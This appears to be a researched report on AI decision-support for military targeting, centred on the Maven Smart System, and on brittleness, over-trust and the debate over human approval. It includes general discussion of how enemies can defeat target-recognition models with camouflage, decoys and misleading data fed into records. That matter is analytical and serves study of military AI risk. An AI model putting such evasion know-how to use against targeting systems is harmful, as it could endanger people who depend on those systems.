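# Brittleness and over-trust in algorithmic decision support for military targeting

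## How algorithms advise on military targets

A decision-support system for targeting is software that analyses military data and advises a human on what to attack and how. The advice may be a box around a vehicle in a satellite image, a list of buildings ranked by importance, or a comparison of the aircraft that could reach a site in time. The human may accept or reject the advice, and a human formally orders the strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that a misidentification by an autonomous weapon can cause harm at once, whereas one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

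Armed forces used decision-support software long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows fixed rules and returns the same answer for the same inputs, so an officer who doubts the result can redo the calculation. Newer systems use machine learning, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match patterns in a large body of data, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An officer who doubts such a model's label for a blurred shape therefore has to check it against another image, another sensor or a source on the ground.

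The commander who decides how much weight to give the advice is responsible for the attack but often lacks the time to repeat the analysis, and may have adopted the software because there was too much data for people to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

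### From objective to strike

Military doctrine divides the path to a strike into steps called the targeting cycle. Forces divide it differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense US, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases. First, commanders set objectives. Staff then identify targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. Next, a unit carries out the mission, which includes finding the listed person or object again on the day of the attack. Finally, analysts assess what the attack achieved. In practice, the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones.

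Software can advise at each step of targeting. If a commander wants an enemy's air defences out of action for two days, a language model can condense the intelligence reports on them while target recognition models, which find and label objects in sensor data, search imagery for radars and launchers. Fusion software compares these detections with intercepted signals, so that a radar that appears in a photograph and transmits from the same spot is listed only once. Other programs nominate sites or people for the target list, rank the list, match each target with a weapon and a unit to deliver it, and draft courses of action (alternative plans). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that after a strike the main US platform can go through damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes.

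Blanchard and Bruun sort such advice into describing (there is a launcher here), predicting (the battery will move tonight) and recommending (strike it with this aircraft). An analyst can check a description against a second image, but has to wait to check a prediction. A recommendation may never get a proper check, because nobody learns how the rejected option would have gone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some predictions rest on physical laws, while others concern how people will act, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Software that forecasts where a missile will land therefore has a much sounder basis than software that forecasts what an enemy general will do.

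Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons, require positive identification before anyone fires. This means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. A correct label from a model is not enough to establish this, because the model may correctly identify a lorry without determining whose it is or what it carries. An identification can also become outdated. A building that held a headquarters when staff put it on the target list may hold something else by the time an aircraft arrives, which is one reason the unit has to identify the target again during the mission.

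### What a Maven user sees and clicks

The running example here is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a wider Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and also produces target recognition models. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose account appears in the online magazine Pirate Wires, the early models could find cars and people in drone footage, but units planned with whiteboards, slides, paper and email, and had no good way to use the results. The programme's founders had not expected this problem and were disappointed. The Maven Smart System is largely a response to it.

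A user of the platform works from a map that draws on drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose figure CSIS repeats. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a video or satellite feed, a yellow box appears around it. The analyst reviews the label and confirms or corrects it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the detection and compares the aircraft and other weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. On stage, Stanley summarized the sequence as "Left click, right click, left click", according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

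An operator who confirms a label agrees only that the shape in the box is, say, a missile launcher. The operator has not thereby checked the database entry that gives the owner of the compound around it, or the ranking that put this launcher above forty others. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and there is a reasonable argument for that. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, so software that gathers the data could leave far more time for thought. CSIS's main evidence, though, is an assessment of a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The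 passage CSIS quotes gives no rate of wrong identifications, and a unit could use the time it saves either to process more targets or to check them more carefully.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo as promising "stable funding" and notes that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations, already used the system. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images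 now get them within minutes, with target detections already marked. His office is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting. A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's statement that the total doubles every six months.

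Most of what outsiders know about Maven comes from Palantir's documents, staged demonstrations and officials who favour the system. Project Maven has for years been exempt from US Freedom of Information Act requests, as Lawfare notes in a review of Manson's book. The public record therefore covers the system's controls well but contains little about how often its advice is wrong.

### Four kinds of component

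A commander meets all this as one screen. Behind it are components of very different kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

Target recognition models are the most familiar kind of targeting algorithm. Developers train them on images in which people have marked the objects of interest. The trained model outputs a location, a label and usually a confidence score for each object it detects. It can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one. Because the image is still available, a trained analyst can check the output against it and disagree.

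Some software scores people or sites by combining many records, such as communications, movements and associations, into an estimate that a person belongs to an armed group or that a building serves one. Israel's Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which scores buildings, are the best-known reported examples. No sensor directly observes membership or military use, and CSET warns that data on human behaviour are hard to use for this reason. The data also over-represent whatever the sensors happened to cover and whatever the enemy wanted them to record. To check a score, an analyst has to go back through the records behind it, which takes much longer than glancing at an image.

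Algorithms can also rank potential targets. Klare describes commanders using Maven to generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and to rank them by strategic importance. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejects the idea of "AI picking the targets". Both accounts can be true, because an officer may approve every strike while the software determines which candidates the officer reads about and in what order.

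Maven began using language models in late 2024. Developers train them on very broad collections of text, so they can do many tasks that nobody specified in advance. In Palantir's demonstrations, which NDTV describes from a report by Wired, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. One Maven tool answers questions about documents that users upload, and another lets them set up assistants for particular jobs. A former technology chief for Maven at the US mapping intelligence agency told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. The characteristic failure of language models is a fluent, confident statement that is false, sometimes with an invented justification, and CSET adds that such models can make users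 more willing to accept a bad recommendation. Errors can also pass from one model to another. If a vision model marks a bus as a launcher, a language model that works from the list of detections may write "three launchers north of the river", and the reader of that sentence sees neither the image nor the confidence score.

The language model that does the writing changed during 2026. Until this year it was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon, which wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes, labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all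 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC report in early October, also published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), found that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A few days later, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with freely downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that users who build applications choose among them. That list covered the whole department, so ChatGPT and Grok are the best-supported names for Maven itself.

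Sankar said the switch had no operational impact, and Michael said users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster. Neither official compared error rates, and whatever analysts had learned about where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong may not apply to the models that replaced it.

The last kind of component is the databases that hold the records and the interface that joins them. Before Maven, analysts might carry printouts from one terminal to another. A single map makes it easier to compare sources, but it also gives every record the same look. An entry from this morning and an entry from eight years ago can appear as identical symbols, and if the old one is wrong, the advice will be wrong even though every model has worked as intended. The tool that ranks strike options depends on the same records. CSIS lists some of the constraints the tool uses but not how the tool weighs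 them, and an outdated fuel figure would be enough to put the wrong aircraft at the top.

### Brittleness, trust and related terms

Suppose developers train a model to find mobile missile launchers using pictures of desert in summer, and war then breaks out in a northern forest in winter. This difference between the training data and the data the model now receives is called a *distribution shift*. A model is *brittle* if its accuracy falls sharply under such a shift. For example, a model that found most launchers on sand might miss most of them under snow, or mistake logging trucks for launchers. Human spotters also do worse in snow, but they know that conditions have changed. The model's output may look the same as it did in the desert, so operators may not notice that it has become less accurate.

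*Opacity* means that a user or tester cannot see why a system gave an output or how far to believe it. An analyst who looks at the box around the logging truck cannot tell whether the model responded to the long load, the tracks in the snow or some texture that no person would notice. A confidence score helps only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. About ninety of every hundred boxes marked "launcher, 90 per cent" should then contain launchers. Calibration can fail when the terrain changes, for example from sand to snow.

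*Over-trust* is a person's reliance on advice beyond what its accuracy in current conditions warrants. A targeting cell over-trusts a system if it approves detections as quickly in snow as in summer, even though the system is less accurate in snow. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice that is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. An officer commits an error of commission by approving a strike on a logging truck that the system flagged, although the drone video plainly shows timber. A crew commits an error of omission by overlooking a launcher in full view because the system did not flag it. Klare uses "automation bias" more loosely, to mean growing reliance on AI targeting in general. The narrower sense is more useful because relying on accurate advice is not a bias.

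People can also trust algorithms too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. For example, after one embarrassing false alarm, a commander might ignore everything the system flags, including a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops.

*Warranted reliance* is reliance that matches the accuracy the advice has shown for a given task in given conditions. A commander might use the boxes to direct analysts' attention in the desert, but in the forest require confirmation from a second sensor before adding any box to the target list. The same commander could reasonably accept the platform's distance calculation and distrust its paragraph on enemy intentions. Deciding how far to rely on each output takes evidence from *operational testing*, which tries out a system with its real users in realistic conditions.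 For the launcher model, that would mean a winter exercise with decoys and a tired crew, and a count of how often crew and software together approve the wrong vehicle.

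## Four views on how far commanders can rely on the advice

Almost everyone accepts that targeting software makes mistakes and that a human should order the strike. They disagree about how far the human's approval justifies relying on the software. US commanders say it makes that reliance sound. Human rights lawyers mostly answer that the person approving has too little time and information to catch the errors. Researchers at CSET think reliance can be justified task by task, within limits that testing reveals. Some legal scholars think focusing on the machine and its operator draws attention away from the institution that chooses the targets, or from the number of targets the software supplies. The positions overlap, and several of their holders would accept part of a rival's argument.

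### Humans decide, and the software lets them see more

In the second week of the US war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video about the command's use of AI that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He said the tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) also reports that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then. Cooper repeated the assurance about human decisions at a Pentagon briefing in April, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. The same month, President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

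In May, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave Congress the reasoning behind these assurances. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) starts with the analysts of 2017, who watched drone video for sixteen hours a day looking for tiny anomalies. People tire at such work and miss things. Software can go through all the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appears, and Stanley says it is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. With Maven's single map to check the alert against, the officer who decides sees more of the evidence, and sooner, than a predecessor would have, and can still say no.

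Palantir's Shyam Sankar makes the same argument when he objects to talk of "AI picking the targets". Defenders of Israeli practice similarly argue that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review the proposed targets together, and that only a commander may order an attack.

This argument compares the software with the process it replaced, which is the right comparison for a commander choosing between them. A list of the software's errors is of little use without a comparison to the errors of an analyst in the fifteenth hour of a shift. Stanley's statement also partly addresses brittleness, although Stanley does not use the word. The Pentagon plans regional computing centres that would fine-tune models (train them further) on local data to recognize, for example, the equipment found in the Pacific. On this approach, a model that does badly in a new theatre needs more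 training. That works if the force can collect local examples before it needs them, and if the enemy does not change its camouflage faster than engineers can retrain the model.

Stanley's evidence is mostly about output. Maven and a companion data platform helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks, and the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. "The question now is not whether it works," Stanley writes. But the number of targets struck would include any strikes on the wrong building. To show that reliance is sound, the Pentagon would have to publish how often approved targets turned out to be wrong, before and after Maven, for similar kinds of target. If an audit found that officers rejected almost none of the software's proposals, and that many of those they approved were wrong, then their review would offer little protection against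 the software's errors.

It is also unclear which steps Cooper and Stanley mean when they describe timelines shrinking from days to seconds. If only the archive search takes seconds, the speed can only help, because the officer can use the saved hours to check the result, but if the whole sequence from detection to approval takes seconds, there is almost no time to check anything. Neither says how much of the remaining time is used for checking.

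### The check is too weak for the errors it has to catch

Critics accept that an officer gives the order but doubt that the officer can do much more. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, set out the case in September 2024 on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. A model recommends targets by matching sensor data and records against patterns in its training data, and a misleading resemblance can cause it to recommend the wrong target. If fighters once misuse a school bus or an ambulance, the system may then mark every school bus and ambulance as a lawful target. A program that searches for a commander's collaborators may pick out someone who merely went to the same school. Gaps in the data can cause similar errors about whole groups, such as treating all civilian men as combatants. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist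 who studies human control of weapons, has written about this kind of bias on the same blog.

Viveros Álvarez's cases are hypothetical, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds some evidence from early trials, in which Maven recognized tanks less reliably than human analysts and did far worse in snow.

Viveros Álvarez argues that the military staff who are supposed to catch such errors tend, under time pressure, to prefer action to inaction and to approve the system's output without thorough verification. Just Security adds that people who rely on software for long enough may lose the skills they need to notice that something is wrong. It also asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs before approval works as a safeguard, and whether someone who must validate hundreds of recommendations under a deadline can have enough of any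 of them. An officer who sees only the final recommendation, without the data and intermediate steps behind it, is in a poor position to disagree.

Viveros Álvarez also responds to the claim that the software errs less often than people do, arguing that even a low error rate puts thousands of lives at risk if the system proposes targets fast enough. For example, a staff that approved 100 targets a month and got 10 wrong might approve 1,000 a month with new software and get 50 wrong. Its error rate would halve, but it would make five times as many wrong strikes. Whether this counts against the software depends on whether the extra 900 strikes are worth making, which the error rate doesn't measure.

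Those who share this diagnosis draw different conclusions from it. Just Security grants that AI may also help reduce civilian harm, and asks US lawmakers for stronger conditions on its use. Human Rights Watch asks for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and calls on states and companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. This was probably the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence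 in the Military Domain*, where the witnesses included staff of Amnesty and Human Rights Watch.

The case depends on the model being mediocre and the checks on it being hurried. Commanders can live with a mediocre model if informed people have time to check it, and a hurried check matters less when the model is nearly always right. Some of Viveros Álvarez's claims also give the case limited support. One is that AI systems will never be perfect, which is also true of human analysts. Another is that published success rates mislead because the systems keep changing. This claim fits a vision model poorly if its developers update it only occasionally, but it fits Maven's language models better, since the Pentagon replaced one supplier's model with others' midyear.

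If trained crews in an exercise run at wartime speed rejected most of the false targets that testers had planted, the result would seriously weaken the critics' position. There is already some experimental evidence against the claim that people defer to machines. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in one experiment were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software.

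### Reliance within tested limits

In *Beyond Targeting*, CSET researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) begin with human error, citing NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a US aircraft's 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent either mistake, so a commander who rejects the software can still strike the wrong target. But armed forces have had a long time to learn how their existing procedures fail, and they have only begun to learn how the software fails. The researchers conclude that forces should adopt the software and find out, for each use, where it stops being dependable.

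Their planned use of software in the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which US forces assign aircraft to targets, shows what such a limit might look like. Staff now need 12 to 18 hours to allocate and schedule the aircraft. Under their plan, software could produce a schedule in minutes, and people would have a few more hours to review and rework it. Suppose the software finds two F-35s and two free pilots for a strike with a certain long-range missile. If the database doesn't record whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, the schedule may be impossible to carry out, though nothing in it will look wrong. A planner who knows about the gap can ring the squadron about the pilots and use the rest of the schedule, without having to decide whether to trust AI in general.

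For the same reason, the authors give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to release to allies, where an invented fact is less likely to do harm. In an earlier paper, CSET proposed that commanders authorize a system for a stated time, place and purpose, that operators in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units recertify regularly. Paul Lushenko, a scholar of military technology, similarly describes tools like Maven in Small Wars Journal (2026) as strong assets that need guidelines on how people use them and who answers for misuse.

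Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede much to the critics. They expect some users to skip their own cross-checks because they assume the system has already done them. They warn that commanders who see how fast the software moves information may cut the people and time that judgement still requires. They also say there are generally no tools yet that detect failures automatically or warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong.

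This last admission raises a problem for their own position, because a limit helps only people who can tell when they have crossed it. Anyone can see that it is snowing, or that today's satellite image is blurrier than the ones the model was trained on, but an enemy can repaint its lorries without commanders noticing. Tested limits are therefore most useful against changes that people can observe, and commanders would need some other protection against the rest, such as a second kind of sensor.

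The authors note that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, that the test "did not go especially well", and that by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. They see this as a model of how soldiers and engineers can improve a tool together, and they recommend putting new tools into command centres during real operations. Users do learn faster that way, but if a targeting tool crosses an unknown limit during a real operation, people may be bombed as a result before its users discover the problem.

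This middle position would lose its basis if software that passed demanding tests then failed in war in ways the tests had not revealed. The position would also weaken if trained and certified operators followed wrong advice as readily as untrained ones, or if commanders knew the limits but ignored them whenever the fighting became intense, because even correct limits would then be useless.

### The fault lies in the institution

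*Beyond Targeting* says that the effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders implement the software and how well people oversee it. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks US leaders have been failing at this. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she compares the Kunduz hospital strike, which killed at least 42 people, with a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. She argues that in both cases the operators read ambiguous information as confirmation that they had found a legitimate target. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Misidentification was thus a well-documented problem before Maven spread through the force.

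The Pentagon also knew how to address the problem. In 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it then hired about 166 people to carry it out. The reasons were military as well as humane, since the same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department dropped the policies, cut the posts and closed the offices. A strike later hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Crootof thinks bad data was probably responsible. She argues that if the public blames the AI, the department can replace the model without fixing the process that failed.

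Crootof writes that AI can "supercharge accidents in war" by spreading the effects of bad data faster and further, and that a human in the loop does not solve the problem, because people defer to machines and badly designed screens confuse them. Crootof agrees with the critics on these points but differs on the remedy. Crootof thinks that good design of the whole process can deal with most of these problems, provided the institution commits to using AI only where appropriate. Crootof does not expect contractors to supply the missing caution, because they have an incentive to overstate what their products can do and US rules protect them from liability for defects.

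Blaming the operator, like blaming the machine, leaves nobody accountable and creates little pressure to find out what went wrong. Criminal law generally punishes people who act wilfully, and an officer who approved a bad target in good faith did not, so the department calls the result a tragic accident.

The institutional view is hard to test because it can fit almost any evidence. If a model mistakes a bus for a launcher, one can always say that a better institution would have tested the model more thoroughly or given the analyst another hour. Comparisons make the view testable. If civilian harm per strike stayed about the same after the Pentagon closed its offices, for similar targets and with similar software, the offices mattered less than Crootof supposes. A run of wrong strikes by a force with current data, enough time and a working review process would also suggest that the software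 accounts for more of the problem.

### More lawful targets, less restraint

Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also look beyond individual bad recommendations, but their argument does not depend on stale data or careless commanders. It would hold even if every recommendation were accurate and every officer checked it properly.

It starts from the structure of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. This law forbids some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, and permits others, but it never requires a force to attack a lawful target. Shereshevsky explains that armed forces leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they cannot find or reach them all. The limits of their capacity have therefore kept destruction well below what the law would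 allow, although nobody designed those limits to do so.

Decision-support systems raise an army's capacity to find targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. At that rate it would produce 18,250 in a year, more than 180 times as many. The law requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it applies this test to each attack separately. Suppose a lawyer could accept an attack on a minor depot that would probably kill two civilians. A force that attacks one such depot a week and a force that attacks fifty a day can both comply with the law, but the second would kill about 350 times as many civilians. Shereshevsky and Shany describe this as a loss of the principle of restraint. They expect the loss to be greatest where hostility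 runs so deep that limited capacity was the main thing holding an army back.

If this is right, it weakens the commanders' case, because better software makes the effect larger. CSET's limits would not address the effect either, since no accuracy test would reveal it. One response Shereshevsky and Shany consider is to presume that software-assisted strikes are illegal once civilian harm passes a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky admits that such a rule might encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

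To strike a target, a force needs aircraft, munitions and a reason as well as a way to find it, and a commander with a longer list of targets could be more selective. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would do much less damage without the software or would strike as much as human staffs could find. In the Iran war, about 5,500 targets had been hit by the day of Cooper's video, when DefenseScoop noted Trump's reported remark that there was "practically nothing left to target". By mid-May Stanley's figure was above 13,000. Trump may only have been boasting, and the two counts may not cover the same things, but this is the pattern one would expect if the supply of targets grows with the means of finding them. The argument would be much weaker if a study found no more strikes or destruction in campaigns with the software than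 in comparable ones without it.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people have different software in mind. Stanley's best example is a vision model that sorts drone video, while Viveros Álvarez worries most about programs that infer who belongs to an armed group. The output of those programs is much harder to check, so both could be right. Five disagreements remain even when everyone is talking about the same component.

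Everyone expects the models to lose some accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but they disagree on how much. Stanley claims that AI often beats a lone analyst but gives no figures. The tank trials that Just Security cites date from Maven's early testing and may be a poor guide to the models in use today. A commander needs to know how analysts perform with and without the software, in the same weather and against the same enemy.

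*Whether failure is visible.* Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence. Failure can also stay hidden after the strike. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. A force in that position cannot count the software's mistakes or successes, so neither its commanders nor anyone else has a basis for confidence in the software.

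Legal scholars often take for granted that operators over-trust algorithmic advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Shereshevsky objects that they seldom cite evidence from targeting and that they overlook algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that research has found where the stakes are high. The same officer can show both tendencies. He might accept the system's identification of a missile launcher in open desert with little scrutiny, but hesitate over a recommendation to bomb a block of flats. It is therefore more useful to ask which conditions produce each response than to ask whether operators trust AI too much.

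*Whether speed prevents checking.* In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment answered "scale" when asked what was new about AI in the Iran war. Commanders see the hours saved as time to think, while critics expect forces to fill them with more targets. Both sides tend to leave out the time spent on checking. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, a new tool needs continuous checking under real conditions, which at first can use up part of the time the tool saves. A force that reports the full time saving from its first months with a tool may not have done this checking.

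CSET's position depends on tests being able to set limits. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Shoker and Dorsey argue that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under pressure or come to rely on them too much. Shoker formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. There is also no agreement on what a test should measure. Just Security lists technical performance, military effectiveness, legal compliance and the protection of civilians, and notes that each may need its own methods. For example, a trial could show that a model finds 19 of 20 launchers without recording whether anyone noticed a clinic nearby.

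## How the models fail outside the conditions they were built for

A target recognition model learns from images in which people have marked the launchers, and it can use any pattern that helps it match those marks. If most of the launchers stand on pale sand and cast long shadows, the model may come to rely on the sand and shadows as well as the launcher's shape. Developers then test the model on images they held back from training. These usually come from the same collection and show the same sand and shadows, so the model scores well even if it relies on them.

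The shortcut fails in a northern forest in January. Training has lowered the model's average error on pictures like those in the collection, but it doesn't limit the error on other pictures. The model may miss a launcher with no sand around it and mark a logging truck with a long shadow as a launcher. An ordinary model also has no output to indicate that a picture is unlike its training data.

### What changes between the test and the war

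A target recognition program can fail when targets are viewed from a new angle. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program that had performed well in perfect conditions. The testers switched from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant to another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. From the side, a missile on its launcher looks like a tube above a row of wheels, but from overhead the wheels are hidden and it looks like a thin rectangle. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Simpson's estimate that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. The figure is his rough estimate from one experiment, and the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles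 all changed at once, so it can't show how much each of them mattered.

Models also lose accuracy when they are used in a new region, even if the scale of the images stays the same. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested vehicle detectors trained on aerial photographs of one place on photographs of another, using new collections from New Zealand and Utah and an older public one. Every photograph showed 12.5 centimetres of ground per pixel, and the vehicles were ordinary ones that nobody was trying to hide. Differences in road layout, vehicle types and light still made the detectors less accurate. The team, which included researchers from the US Army's laboratory, then adapted the detectors to the new region. This raised a standard accuracy score by 4 to 23 per cent, a rough indication of how much accuracy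 the detectors had lost.

Camouflage makes vehicles harder to recognize because it covers the parts that distinguish one type from another and reduces contrast with the background. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially because the detector had trouble identifying the type of vehicle, even though most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see. Six of the seven types in the camouflage test have a hull, tracks, a turret and a barrel, and branches over the turret hide much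 of what distinguishes a tank from a self-propelled howitzer. Drone and satellite images show far less detail than these photographs, so the problem is probably worse from above.

Some targets are too rare for a model to learn properly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, puts the training set for a single algorithm at around 10,000 accurately labelled images. Collecting that many images from every side is easy for pedestrians but hardly possible for a Russian or Chinese air defence missile. War also creates objects that the training images don't include. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the early models could not distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which made the models useless for damage assessment. A force that relied on such a model might strike a tank it had already destroyed. The labels can also be poor. Project Maven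 first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery.

An enemy can deliberately look for whatever makes a model fail, unlike snow or jungle, which affect it by accident. The enemy can hide real equipment, display false equipment, or feed misleading data into the records that the software reads. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns of inputs that cause a system to classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. Good decoys fool people too, but a model that relies on shortcuts may also accept decoys that no person would.

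Deception also makes average scores less useful. If a model misses one launcher in ten in varied natural conditions, its misses will usually be scattered. But if the enemy finds a cover that works, it can put the same cover on every launcher, and the model may miss nearly all of them. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), by a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, concludes that models trained on a fixed set of data risk going out of date quickly. Targeting needs labels that keep up with new variants and camouflage.

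### The figures from the field

In December 2017 Project Maven sent its first model to the Middle East to search drone video. A week into combat trials, the model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Manson says in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the first analysts to try the models in Somalia soon stopped using them. The software judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes flickered on and off, and it flagged everything. The team sent a specialist to work beside the analysts and help them tune it, and eventually a model picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. The 80 per cent figure did not show how many things the software flagged for no reason, so analysts could still find a tool with that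 accuracy unusable.

Later models lost much of their accuracy when they were used in new places. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine in 2022.

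The most quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, repeats these figures. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the analysts worked with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasized deserts. Neither account gives a figure for the analysts in bad weather. People also see less in fog, so Maven's bad-weather figure can't fairly be compared with the analysts' 84 per cent. Having any human figure is unusual, since Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline.

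These numbers do not form a trend, because the tests used different targets and sensors, and probably different definitions of a correct answer. The numbers are also old. Simpson's program was an experiment in 2021, and suppliers have had nearly three years to improve on the models behind the Bloomberg figures.

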